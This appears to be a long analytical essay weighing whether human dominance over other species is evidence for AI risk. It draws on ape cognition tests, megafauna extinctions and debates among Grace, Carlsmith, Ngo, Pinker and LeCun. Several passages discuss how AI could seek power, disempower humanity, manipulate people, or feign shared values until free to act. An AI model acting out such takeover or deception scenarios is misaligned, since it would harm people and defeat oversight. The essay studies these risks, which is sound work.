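| Using a stick to get a reward that is out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

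The children and the chimpanzees did equally well overall on the physical tasks, although each group did better on some of them. Chimpanzees were about three times as likely as children to succeed with the stick. The children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social tasks, with by far the largest gap in learning from a demonstration.

These results count against the idea that humans are smarter in every domain from an early age, but we can conclude less from them about adults. Adult humans far surpass chimpanzees at physical reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this largely to culture, but children's brains also keep maturing after the age of two and a half, and a single test at that age cannot separate the two causes. The researchers also acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts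 as a special case, because the children did better than both ape species on three tasks about causes that did not involve handling a tool.

Humans also designed and gave the tests, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies of the same social tasks found no sign that apes performed differently with humans than with other apes. Later work has narrowed the social gap somewhat. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees will look towards the place where another individual wrongly believes an object is, even though the chimpanzees themselves know it has gone. This suggests they have at least some grasp of false beliefs, an ability researchers once thought uniquely human.

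Other animals have since taken versions of the same tests. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons scored largely like the apes. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the tests for eight hand-raised ravens. At four months old, the ravens already performed much like adult apes in tasks on quantities, causes and social skills. The samples are small, but the results fit Carlsmith's doubt. Several very different species can solve the kinds of problem that chimpanzees solve, and none has anything like human power.

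### Individual intelligence or accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that humans owe their success to knowledge accumulated over generations. Citing Henrich, Carlsmith writes that a single human without education or help would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Grace turns this into an objection to the argument from dominance. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks from across the ocean, along with electricity, furniture and a telephone. Bob's power comes mostly from other people's intelligence. Many people between Alice's time and his worked things out and passed them on, and banks, messaging and markets let huge numbers of people coordinate. Grace concludes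 that we should not expect an AI merely as smart as a human to do much better than Alice by its intelligence alone, which she says would achieve "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

The objection also applies to an AI that is somewhat smarter than any human. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of his century, worked on it. Grace thinks that people who imagine one clever machine inventing weapons no government can match are comparing the machine with a single person, when they should compare it with a whole society.

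Grace's evidence from differences between living people is weaker. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. But humans may all be so close in ability that we can learn little from these comparisons about a much larger gap. Grace responds that the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above random play. Chess skill evidently varies a great deal between people, but their ability to gain power may not vary as much.

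Grace is right that individual intelligence is not enough to explain human dominance, but culture cannot be the whole explanation either, because a mind must be able to absorb a culture to benefit from it. The chimpanzees in the 2007 study had grown up in close contact with humans, yet only 10% of their attempts to learn from a demonstration succeeded. Carlsmith avoids opposing intelligence to culture by counting communication and cooperation as parts of intelligence, and by adding that humans use these abilities together with inherited technology.

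There is also some evidence that social learning and individual problem-solving evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in zoos, so their surroundings were similar, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. One would expect this if generations of learning from others had favoured better brains, but a comparison of two species cannot rule out other causes.

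The claim that humans dominate because they are intelligent is therefore true only in a broad sense. Humans have minds that can share knowledge and build on it, and over many generations this made them powerful. An AI would have to match or surpass human societies at accumulating knowledge in this way, and beating individual people at tests would not show that it could.

### What intelligence does for birds

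Birds provide a test of whether intelligence helps animals that have no accumulated technology. People have often released birds in places where the species did not already live, and only some of these introductions have succeeded. In a global database of 645 introductions of 195 species, larger brains went with greater success, even after biologists allowed for how closely the species were related and how much effort people had put into each introduction. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* also links brain size relative to body size with birds' recent spread into cities. The usual explanation is that bigger brains let birds change their behaviour when conditions change.

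This evidence is better than the human case in that it comes from many species. But brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, and birds can settle in a new country without dominating it. The result supports the claim that intelligence helps in unfamiliar surroundings, which is much weaker than the claim that it brings dominance.

Intelligence can also become a disadvantage in captivity. *Nature calls*, a study of captive parrots, found that species with relatively large brains were the most prone to certain repetitive behaviours that indicate poor welfare. Relative brain size explained over 25% of the variation in behaviours such as biting the cage bars. Monk parakeets, which are highly successful invaders in the wild, were among the species that did badly in cages. A parrot's intelligence is much less useful when someone else decides where it goes and what it eats. Similarly, how much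 an AI could do with its intelligence would depend on what people allowed, at least until it could get round their restrictions.

### Copies, shared knowledge and the human library

Defenders of the argument from dominance can accept nearly everything Grace says about culture, because AI systems could have the advantages of culture too. Carlsmith points out that artificial systems are much easier to edit and duplicate than brains, and that information is easier to transfer between them. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years. But once engineers have trained a system that can do the same work, they can make another by copying a file and finding a computer to run it on. A hundred thousand copies would be a workforce the size of the Manhattan Project's. Ngo therefore expects copying and cultural learning among many AIs to matter in the transition from human-level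 AI to superintelligence.

AI systems would also not have to start where Alice did, since they can read much of what humans have written. Grace herself guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating, which would perhaps leave them better placed to compete than the usual argument implies. Her objection is much stronger against a lone machine slightly smarter than a person than against a large population of machines that share what they learn.

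Speed could widen the gap further. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer chip can run about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerves at a few hundred metres a second, and light travels through an optical cable about a million times faster. An AI would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, since one step of thought may take a computer many cycles, but these ratios show that the physical limits on brains do not apply to minds in general.

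Still, Grace lists several things that copying does not provide. Some knowledge is unwritten and held in customs or the layout of a factory. Much of a person's power also comes from being a citizen, an employee or an owner, and people may refuse AI systems these positions. If an AI does valuable work, its human owners may keep the money. The outcome also depends on the AI systems' total capability. Systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Grace also argues that AI agents would compete with humans who have advanced AI tools, so the agents' advantage might be smaller than a comparison with unaided people suggests.

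She tests the argument on corporations too. A large company pursues goals, has abilities far beyond any individual's, and seeks power, and its goals are not quite the ones the public would choose for it. Companies cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity. This is a good counterexample to the bare claim that anything more capable than a person ends up ruling people. Carlsmith replies that a corporation consists of humans, so human abilities limit it and human values guide it in ways that would not apply to a corporation made entirely of AIs. The reply seems right, but it implies that superior ability alone is not enough to explain the danger.

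The hardest question is whether AI would gain an advantage over us as large as ours over chimpanzees. We may have gained ours by crossing a threshold beyond which each generation could build on what the previous one knew. If so, an AI that thinks better than we do would be on the same side of that threshold as us, and its advantage might be one of degree. Or the ability to copy a trained mind in minutes might be a second threshold, as important as the first. We cannot settle this from the human case, because it contains only one such transition.

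### The step about aims

Carlsmith considers his last reservation more important than the others. Chimpanzees did not deliberately steer the evolutionary process that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI and so have a chance to influence what it wants. Carlsmith adds that whether this control will be good enough is a further question, and that comparing machine learning with evolution is "somewhat sobering" on this point.

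Human dominance does show that a powerful species can threaten a weaker one without hating it. People never planned to take control of gorillas, but gained power over them while pursuing food, land and wealth. This partly answers another of Grace's objections, which is that taking over the universe requires far too much effort to be a sensible way to achieve most goals. She would like some good romance, for example, and supposes that ruling the universe would help, but she doesn't spend her time trying to take it over. An AI might also never judge a takeover worthwhile, yet still come to control the things people depend on while pursuing something else. Whether this would happen depends on what the AI wants and how easily it could achieve it, and the gorilla example isn't evidence about either.

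The human case also cannot show how often powerful minds have dangerous aims, because humans share one broad set of drives from one evolutionary history. Under the orthogonality thesis, another intelligent agent could have very different drives. Ngo points out that human success depended on a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as on intelligence. An AI with our intelligence but no such drive might not seek power. Finding out whether an AI would acquire a similar drive requires studying how it is trained.

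Grace gives reasons to think that an AI's aims might turn out well enough. Some people worry that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one part, such as our dislike of boredom, would lead to a terrible future. Grace replies that a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but AI image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. A system that learns values from many examples might likewise get them nearly right. She acknowledges a weakness in this comparison, which is that a system might learn what people value and only pretend to share those values until it was free to act. Such pretence would be harder to detect than a mistake in a face. Grace also notes that taking over the world makes sense only for an agent with long-term goals. Someone who only wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to stop and gather resources.

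Ngo is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI, and next most confident that misaligned superintelligent agents would gain control. He is less confident that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals at all. He judges each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones in his argument are true. The two claims he trusts least both concern the AI's goals, and he concedes that his arguments about them may rely too much on treating AI as if it were human.

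The strength of the argument depends heavily on how likely misaligned goals are. Suppose someone gives each of Ngo's four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If they lower only the chance of misaligned goals to 10%, the total falls to about 5%. Two people can therefore agree about apes, intelligence and human power, but reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight because they disagree about AIs' goals.

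The problem deserves attention even if we are uncertain about AIs' aims. Ngo borrows an illustration from Russell, in which humanity receives a message that aliens will land on Earth within the next century. Even if we doubted the message and the aliens' hostility, we should still put a great deal of effort into preparing. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to a chance of catastrophe far below 1%, because a figure that low would probably mean that the concepts behind the worry were flawed.

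Carlsmith's own case for concern shows what a separate argument about aims has to cover. He argues that people will have strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and understand power, and that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive enough to use. Some deployed systems would then seek power and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars. If this continued, it could permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, whose contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the people trying to stop it, as a power-seeking AI would. None of the premises in his argument is about other species. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

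## What happened to the species that humans came to dominate

Gorillas are the usual example of a species at the mercy of a smarter one, but early humans shared the world with about 6,000 other mammal species. Biologists know roughly when many of them died out and where people were living at the time, so we can ask how dominated species have usually fared and why only some survived.

### The loss of the large mammals

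*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) lists 351 mammal species that have died out in the last 126,000 years, out of 6,065 alive at the start. Only 80 of them appear in historical reports since 1500, and the rest are known only from bones. Losing 351 species would have taken about 1.75 million years at the extinction rate the paper estimates for the start of the period, but would take about 810 years at today's rate.

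Large animals died out at the highest rates. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more. Eleven survive: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two large relatives of cattle. The other 46 include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Very few mammal species weighing one to nine kilograms died out. Svenning and colleagues know of no other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years that hit large animals so selectively.

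The losses roughly followed the order in which people spread. Australia lost most of its large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while the main losses in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. New Zealand's giant flightless birds, the moas, lasted until about 600 years ago. Africa and southern Asia lost the fewest large mammals. One explanation is that animals there had lived alongside human ancestors for millions of years and had adapted to being hunted by them, whereas those in Australia and the Americas had no experience of humans.

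### Climate or people?

The climate also changed sharply during this period, and scientists have argued about the cause of the extinctions for more than 200 years. Andermann and colleagues simulated the decline in the number of species using an extinction rate that depended on one variable at a time, then compared each result with the actual decline. The simulation based on human population density reproduced the losses with 96% accuracy. The one based on global temperature reached 64%, little better than the 59% from a model with a constant extinction rate.

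The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because human numbers and extinctions both rose steeply towards the present, and many other things that rose the same way would also fit well. Andermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a single global temperature curve misses regional changes in climate. Their regional evidence is more persuasive. Extinctions in North America sped up between 21,000 and 11,000 years ago, and people arrived between 24,000 and 12,000 years ago. Continents outside the Americas showed no matching rise, though a worldwide change in climate should have produced one. The evidence from Australia is less clear, because one of the two models that fit its fossils has extinctions speeding up around the time people arrived, but the other has no increase until the last four centuries.

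Svenning and colleagues add that earlier ice ages were at least as severe and caused no such losses. Elephants and their relatives had lived through many swings in climate, over 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America, before they disappeared from both.

On the other hand, there is little physical evidence that people hunted these animals. *Destructive by nature?* notes that archaeological sites with their remains are rare, and that two elaborate recent studies reached opposite conclusions, with one attributing the extinctions to climate and the other to people. *Australia's First Peoples* concludes that a cut on the leg bone of an extinct Australian kangaroo, once thought to be a sign of butchery, was made after the bone had dried out or, more likely, fossilized, perhaps by someone collecting fossils. According to *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides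 a molecular phylogeny*, a handful of well-dated fossils could still shift the evidence for Australia and New Guinea toward either explanation.

The studies that attribute the extinctions to people are also not fully independent, because some share authors or data. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared losses country by country. Its co-author Søren Faurby also worked on Andermann's study, and another co-author, Jens-Christian Svenning, led the 2024 review. Andermann's study and the 2024 review use the same database of mammals, so an error in it could affect both.

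Most current work gives humans at least part of the blame for extinctions like the mammoths', and partial blame is enough for the argument from dominance. If a changing climate weakened the mammoths and hunters killed the last of them, their survival still depended on what people did.

### Brain size and the carnivores of East Africa

These extinctions are linked to people, but not to intelligence in particular. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues looked for a more direct link to intelligence in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (2020). Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. Their brains grew from less than 500 cubic centimetres to around 1,500 over the last few million years, and East Africa lost most of its large carnivores over the same period.

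The researchers used 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. They separated species heavier than 21 kilograms from smaller ones, because large carnivores depend on occasional big kills that hominins could steal or compete for. They then tested whether extinction rates changed with hominin brain size, temperature, rainfall, water shortage or forest cover. For comparison, they fitted models in which the rate could jump at any time without a specified cause.

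Small carnivores died out at a steady rate, while large carnivores died out faster and faster. Both brain size and forest cover explained this acceleration much better than temperature or rainfall did. But forests shrank as brains grew, and either trend accounts for 87% of the variation in the other, so the fossils alone can't show which of them mattered.

Faurby and colleagues also tried to separate the two in other ways. They measured how the share of large species among Africa's carnivores varies today with climate, forest and human presence. If climate and forest had affected carnivores in the past as they do today, this share should have stayed nearly constant, but it fell steadily. They also looked at North America, where forests shrank too but hominins were absent until people arrived near the end of the period. The share of large carnivores there rose slightly, from 34–37% to 42–43%.

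These checks make hominins a more likely cause than forests, but they don't single out brain size. Hominins' tools and numbers probably increased along with their brains, and any of these could have caused the losses. In the comparison across modern Africa, more forest was associated with fewer large carnivores under one statistical method and with more under another. East Africa also provides only one history, so there are no other cases to help rule out a coincidence between two long trends.

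In the best model, brain size affected extinctions for the whole four million years. The oldest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old, so the effect would predate them. Faurby and colleagues suggest that early hominins drove carnivores away from their kills, perhaps with thorny branches, and took up hunting later. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* accepts the link with brain size but argues that hominins hunted for themselves instead of stealing kills. If the effect started that early, hominins were displacing rivals when their brains were about a third the size of ours, and their power grew gradually rather than beginning at some threshold. However, the evidence against a later start is only moderate.

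Intelligence may also have helped animals survive human domination. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that mammals with small brains were more likely to die out.

### Fewer wild animals and more livestock

A species can lose nearly all its members and still exist, so counting extinctions understates the change. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals together. The Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes now. Humans and domesticated mammals have reached about 1,100 million tonnes, so wild mammals make up about 5% of the total weight of mammals.

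The total weight of whales, seals and other marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, while only about 2% of their species have died out.

Estimates for earlier periods are much rougher. Our World in Data reports that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by about 85% over the last 100,000 years. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that people who repeat such estimates largely ignore how uncertain the ancient figures are. If there were more large plant-eaters than researchers have assumed, the decline was steeper.

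### Killing and side effects

People have harmed other species both by killing them and by changing their habitats. The Intergovernmental Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews the science for governments, has ranked the main causes of biodiversity loss. Andermann and colleagues report that changes in land and sea use rank first, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting and fishing, then climate change and pollution. The largest cause today is therefore a side effect of people pursuing other goals. When a farmer clears a forest to make a field, the animals there lose their home even if the farmer never thinks about them.

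Side effects can reach well beyond the cleared land. *Landscape-level human disturbance results in loss and contraction of mammalian populations*, a camera-trap study of tropical forests, found that the density of people in the surrounding area was the best single predictor of how many mammal species a forest had. Forests with more people around them had fewer species, even though most of the sites were inside protected areas. Species that people introduce can also do harm. The dingo, a kind of dog that people brought to Australia, may have wiped out the thylacine, a marsupial predator, on the mainland. The thylacine disappeared there around the time the dingo arrived.

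Direct killing remains a major threat to large animals. ScienceAlert cites a 2019 study that found 98% of endangered large species were at risk because people eat them. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people there ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, more than half the estimated weight of all the mammals the region's forests supported in 2000.

Hunters usually want meat and would be better off if the species survived. Large animals breed slowly, so even moderate hunting can kill them faster than they reproduce. Most human-caused extinctions are therefore unintended, including many in which people killed the animals deliberately.

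### What decided each species' fate

Extinction is only one of the possible outcomes for a species that humans dominate. Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee, once lived across the North Pacific, and hunters killed off the last population in the eighteenth century. The animals were huge, edible and easy to catch, and nobody had a reason to keep them alive.

People keep billions of chickens because they want the eggs and meat, and because chickens breed readily in captivity. The species is safe as long as that demand lasts, but individual birds have almost no control over their lives and most die young. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, went extinct despite its usefulness to people, while its domesticated descendants live on farms all over the world.

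Dogs owe their position largely to human affection. Many still work, but people keep far more dogs for company than they need for herding or hunting. A pet dog usually lives much better than a farmed chicken, though its owner still decides where it lives and whether it breeds.

Rats do well without human goodwill because they breed quickly and live on food that people store or throw away. Some larger animals also cope with living near people. According to Our World in Data, deer and boar make up almost half the weight of all wild land mammals.

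Mountain gorillas survive in a few African national parks, where rangers guard them against poachers. They get this protection because people find them impressive and can pay for the rangers. Protection can work very well. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe has more than 160 times as many bison as in the early 1960s, and more than 19 times as many wolves. They attribute Europe's recoveries to greater tolerance of large animals and note that most such recoveries are in rich regions. People could become less tolerant, or no longer have the money for protection.

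Of these survivors, only rats owe their success to something people cannot easily take away. Chickens depend on people wanting to eat them, dogs on people's affection, and gorillas on people's willingness to pay. Humans living under a more powerful AI would similarly depend on its goodwill unless, like rats, they could get by without it.

### How the reference class changes the answer

Any odds drawn from this history depend heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to the new one to estimate its odds. For all mammals, dividing the number of species lost by the number that once existed gives 351 / 6,065 = 5.8%. The table uses counts from Andermann and colleagues, except for the largest plant-eaters, whose figures come from Svenning and colleagues.

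| Reference class | Species at the start | Species lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats | 1,153 | 13 | 1.1% |
| Mammals found only in Africa | 1,027 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Primates | 430 | 23 | 5.3% |
| All mammals | 6,065 | 351 | 5.8% |
| Mammals found only in the Caribbean | 92 | 47 | 51% |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more | 57 | 46 | 81% |
| Elephants and their relatives | 17 | 15 | 88% |
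| Other human species | at least 4 | all | 100% |

The last row covers the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and two small-bodied island species, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*. All four lived within the last 126,000 years, and none survives. This row is the most alarming but also the weakest evidence. With only four cases, even if each species had just a 50% chance of extinction, all of them would die out one time in 16. Scientists don't know how large a part our species played in their disappearance. Many living people also carry some Neanderthal or Denisovan DNA.

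Humans resemble several of these classes. We are primates. Like elephants, we are fairly large and slow to breed, though we are far more numerous. We might compete with AI for land and energy, as other human species presumably competed with our ancestors for food. The data on mammals don't show which of these resemblances matters most.

The size of the loss also depends on how we measure it and when we stop counting. Since the 1850s, marine mammals have lost about 2% of their species and about 70% of their total biomass. Using the current threat status of each species, Andermann and colleagues predict another 558 mammal extinctions by 2100, which would raise the total for all mammals to 909 out of 6,065 species, or 15%.

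All these shares also describe only how humans treat other species, and an AI might be much kinder or much more destructive.

### Trading with ants and keeping bees

Some people hope that a powerful AI would trade with humans instead of destroying them. A common reply is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that we don't because we can't tell ants what we want or find out what they would accept in return. The reply assumes instead that ants have nothing to offer us, or nothing we couldn't simply take. But ants could do many useful jobs, such as mending things in places too small for human hands, or leaving a kitchen before its owner puts down poison. AI systems can already talk to us, so the communication problem that prevents trade with ants would not apply.

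Grace is right that communication matters for trade, but the stronger side must also gain more by trading than by taking. Suppose a person's work is worth 5 units a day to an AI, while the land and energy that support the person would be worth 8 if the AI used them to run machines. The AI gets at most 5 by trading and 8 by taking the land and energy. If it can take them easily and has no other reason to respect people's property, it will. At first AI systems would need people to build chips and run power stations, but people would lose bargaining power as machines took over this work.

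Both sides must also be able to keep a bargain. An AI might offer to leave people alone in exchange for territory, but some people might then sabotage the deal. Ants can't keep a bargain either, because no ant could promise that the rest of the colony would stay out of a kitchen.

Beekeeping suggests that two species can cooperate without a bargain. A keeper provides a hive and some protection and takes part of the honey. Biologists call this mutualism because both species benefit, and it needs no language. But the keeper has far more control than the bees. Before opening a hive, a keeper blows smoke into it. The bees react as if a forest fire were coming and fill up on honey to flee with, which makes it harder for them to sting. An AI that understood people much better than they understood it could manipulate them in similar ways. Beekeeping also lasts only as long as the keeper wants what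 the bees provide.

### Whether a little kindness would be enough

People spend money protecting animals that do nothing for them, which offers some hope that an AI might protect humans even if they were of no use to it. Some alignment researchers think an AI might care about humans slightly, perhaps because it learned from human writing, and that this would be enough to save them. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If an AI could collect all of the Sun's light and gave humans a millionth of it, they would have about 2,000 times as much as now reaches the Earth.

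Critics reply that an AI would give up the most by sparing humans at the start, when nearly all of its resources would be on Earth. AI systems that competed with one another might also lose any preference that slowed them down. A weak preference for protecting others can coexist with a stronger one that leads to harming them. For example, societies that pay for nature reserves spend far more on meat, milk and eggs, and the total mass of domesticated mammals is now much greater than that of wild ones.

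Much of this disagreement is about how training might go wrong. A badly trained AI might still have some concern for people if it ended up with a distorted version of human values, but there would be no reason to expect any concern if its goals were unrelated to human values.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to be strange and unlike ours. Their main reason for doubting that an AI would conserve us, given on the If Anyone Builds It page *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, is that the human wish to preserve nature is an accident of our psychology, and an AI is unlikely to share it. They add that even an AI with a similar wish might not treat us well. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and many would gladly get rid of malaria mosquitoes. People might also want to change some of the animals they preserved.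 Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that, with good enough technology, we would alter screwworm flies so that their larvae no longer ate living flesh. An AI that found some human feeling as repugnant as we find this might preserve a version of humanity without it, such as one that could not feel loneliness.

The If Anyone Builds It page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* treats all such survival scenarios as unlikely and predicts that an AI would most probably consume the Earth for resources, wiping out humanity in the process. This forecast depends on a view of what AI systems would want, which the history of other species can't confirm. The page's point about selective conservation has better support, since people have done far more to protect bison and gorillas than earwigs. Human concern for mammals is just as selective, yet about 94% of the mammal species alive 126,000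 years ago still exist, though many in much smaller numbers.

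## The argument from human cooperation

People treat each other far better than they treated the moas or Steller's sea cow, and the cooperative reading starts from that difference. The argument runs as follows:

1. Humans are general intelligences.
2. Most humans do not seek to dominate others, and do not harm them even when they could.
3. More intelligent humans are no more domineering than other humans.
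4. So general intelligence does not by itself bring danger.

If the conclusion is only that general intelligence does not guarantee danger, one peaceful person proves it. Showing that extra intelligence does not make danger more likely takes much more evidence, because that claim is about how behaviour changes as intelligence rises, including far above the human range.

### Horns, hormones and clever employees

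In their Scientific American essay, LeCun and Zador argue that intelligence, like horns or sharp claws, helps an animal survive but does not create a wish to dominate. They support this with differences between the sexes. Male elephants, unlike females, often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, and male orangutans sometimes fight over females. The males are presumably no more intelligent than the females, so something else must explain the fighting, and LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone.

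This is only weak evidence that an agent without hormones would be safe. Testosterone helps make male elephants fight, but fighting evolved because the winners gained mates. An agent that could work out that it would gain from dominance would not need testosterone to seek it.

LeCun and Zador add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. In a later social media post, described in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun wrote that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", and that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. He expects AI to surpass humans in every domain and still serve them, like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". He also thinks AI would not compete with us for resources, because people would decide its goals.

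Clever people often work for less clever ones, so ability and obedience can go together. But the observation about bosses is weaker evidence than it seems. In a company of 1,000 people that chose its boss by lottery, the boss would be the smartest person only one time in 1,000. Even if intelligence greatly improved people's chances, someone other than the smartest person would usually become the boss. A better test would be whether leaders are more intelligent than average, and LeCun and Zador give no figures on that.

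Employees also have reasons to obey that may not apply to an AI. They need their salaries, and one engineer, however brilliant, cannot take over a company if everyone else in it objects. Some dictators began as trusted subordinates and obeyed until they had enough support to stop.

### Pinker's version

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker separates intelligence from goals, as LeCun and Zador do. Natural selection is competitive, so human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and gathering resources. Pinker thinks people mistake this feature of one primate for a feature of intelligence in general. He writes that there is "no law of complex systems" that forces intelligent agents to become megalomaniacs. The introduction to his essay quotes him attributing despots and serial killers to "testosterone-sensitive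 circuits" that natural selection shaped in our species.

Pinker relies on human society as well as human psychology. He argues that norms and institutions determine how free people are much more than technology does. If better technology led to repression, he reasons, Western countries should have become steadily less free. But their governments jailed and guillotined thinkers when the best technology was pen and ink. He concludes that a society with open debate and sound institutions can adapt and keep its technology under control.

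In his examples, people restrain other people, who can lose an election or go to prison. This gives some reason to think that institutions could control how people use AI. The examples don't show whether institutions could restrain an AI that acted on its own, because such an AI might not fear prison.

### Power as a means to other ends

The usual reply to LeCun and Pinker is instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent can seek power as a means to something else without having any drive for it. A manager may fight for control of a company only because she needs it to carry out a plan. Some readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* made the same point after Pinker mocked the idea that an AI would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", and one complained that he seemed not to know the concept.

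That is a little unfair, because Pinker also considers machines that do harm without wanting to rule. In one of his examples, an AI given the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam floods a town because it does not care about the people there. Pinker thinks such stories are self-refuting, because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. They also require an AI clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant.

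Pinker's objection applies to an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but not to one that understands them and has a different goal. Testing might not reveal that goal if the AI behaved well until it had power. Pinker also doubts that an AI could get the chips and robots it needed unless people worked to give it control of them. But people might do that willingly if the AI was useful.

The reply also argues that the human evidence is hard to interpret. Power would help most people achieve their goals, yet most never try to gain much of it. They may hold back out of kindness, or because their neighbours would resist and the courts would punish them. Few people get the chance to dominate others at little risk to themselves, so there is much less evidence about what people do "when they could" than the argument assumes.

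### How often humans kill each other

The broadest evidence on human peacefulness comes from a comparison with other mammals. Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share caused by members of the same species, including infanticide and cannibalism as well as fights between adults. The average was 0.3%, or about one death in 330. Such killings occurred in nearly 40% of the species. Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016) reproduces a chart in which meerkats rank highest, with over 19% of their deaths caused by other meerkats.

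Related species tend to have similar rates, so Gómez and colleagues could predict the human rate from our place in the mammal family tree. They predicted 2%, about seven times the average for mammals. Primates are a violent group, and humans are also social and territorial. Species with either trait kill their own kind more often than other mammals do. But ancestry does not fully determine the rate, since chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives and their rates differ strongly.

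The researchers then compared the prediction with records from about 600 human populations, ranging from Stone Age skeletons to modern statistics. In prehistoric bands and tribes, violence caused about the same share of deaths as the family tree predicts. The share was larger in chiefdoms and in most historical periods up to the end of the Middle Ages, and much smaller over the last 500 years. In state societies it is below 2%. Gómez said in Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence* that evolutionary history is "not a total straitjacket".

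These results give the cooperative reading some support, because a species with a violent ancestry now lives fairly peacefully in large societies. They give less support to the idea that intelligence explains the peace, since human intelligence presumably changed little between the Middle Ages and today, while the rate of killing fell markedly. Gómez and colleagues link the low rate of killing in states to governments' monopoly on the legitimate use of force. If they are right, many people are peaceful partly because a stronger power would stop them from being violent.

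The older figures are uncertain. Skeletons can understate past violence because many fatal injuries leave no mark on bones, and battlefield graves can overstate it. The researchers checked for both problems and found that the overall pattern held. Their method also combines kinds of killing that may be largely unrelated. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) argue in *Origins of violence* that infanticide, cannibalism and the killing of adults have distinct functions and should be studied separately.

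Majolo and colleagues compared five types of aggression in 100 kinds of primate, including humans. Species in which adults killed members of their own group were also more likely to kill outsiders, but everyday threats, chases and bites were only weakly linked to killing. Infrequent fighting within a species therefore doesn't necessarily mean that killing is rare.

Counting deaths also misses domination that does not kill. A conqueror who enslaved a city without killing anyone would not appear in these figures, though such a conquest is close to what people fear from AI.

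### Anger and planning

*Honor in the Wild* summarises the primatologist Richard Wrangham's explanation for how humans can be so calm in daily life and still so dangerous. He distinguishes reactive aggression, an emotional response to a threat, from proactive aggression, a deliberate attack for a reward. A man who punches someone for insulting him is reacting, while a man who waits outside a bank to rob a customer has planned his attack. Wrangham thinks that our ancestors gained self-control as they became tamer, and that this made them less likely to lash out, better at planned violence, and better able to work together to expel or execute bullies in their own groups.

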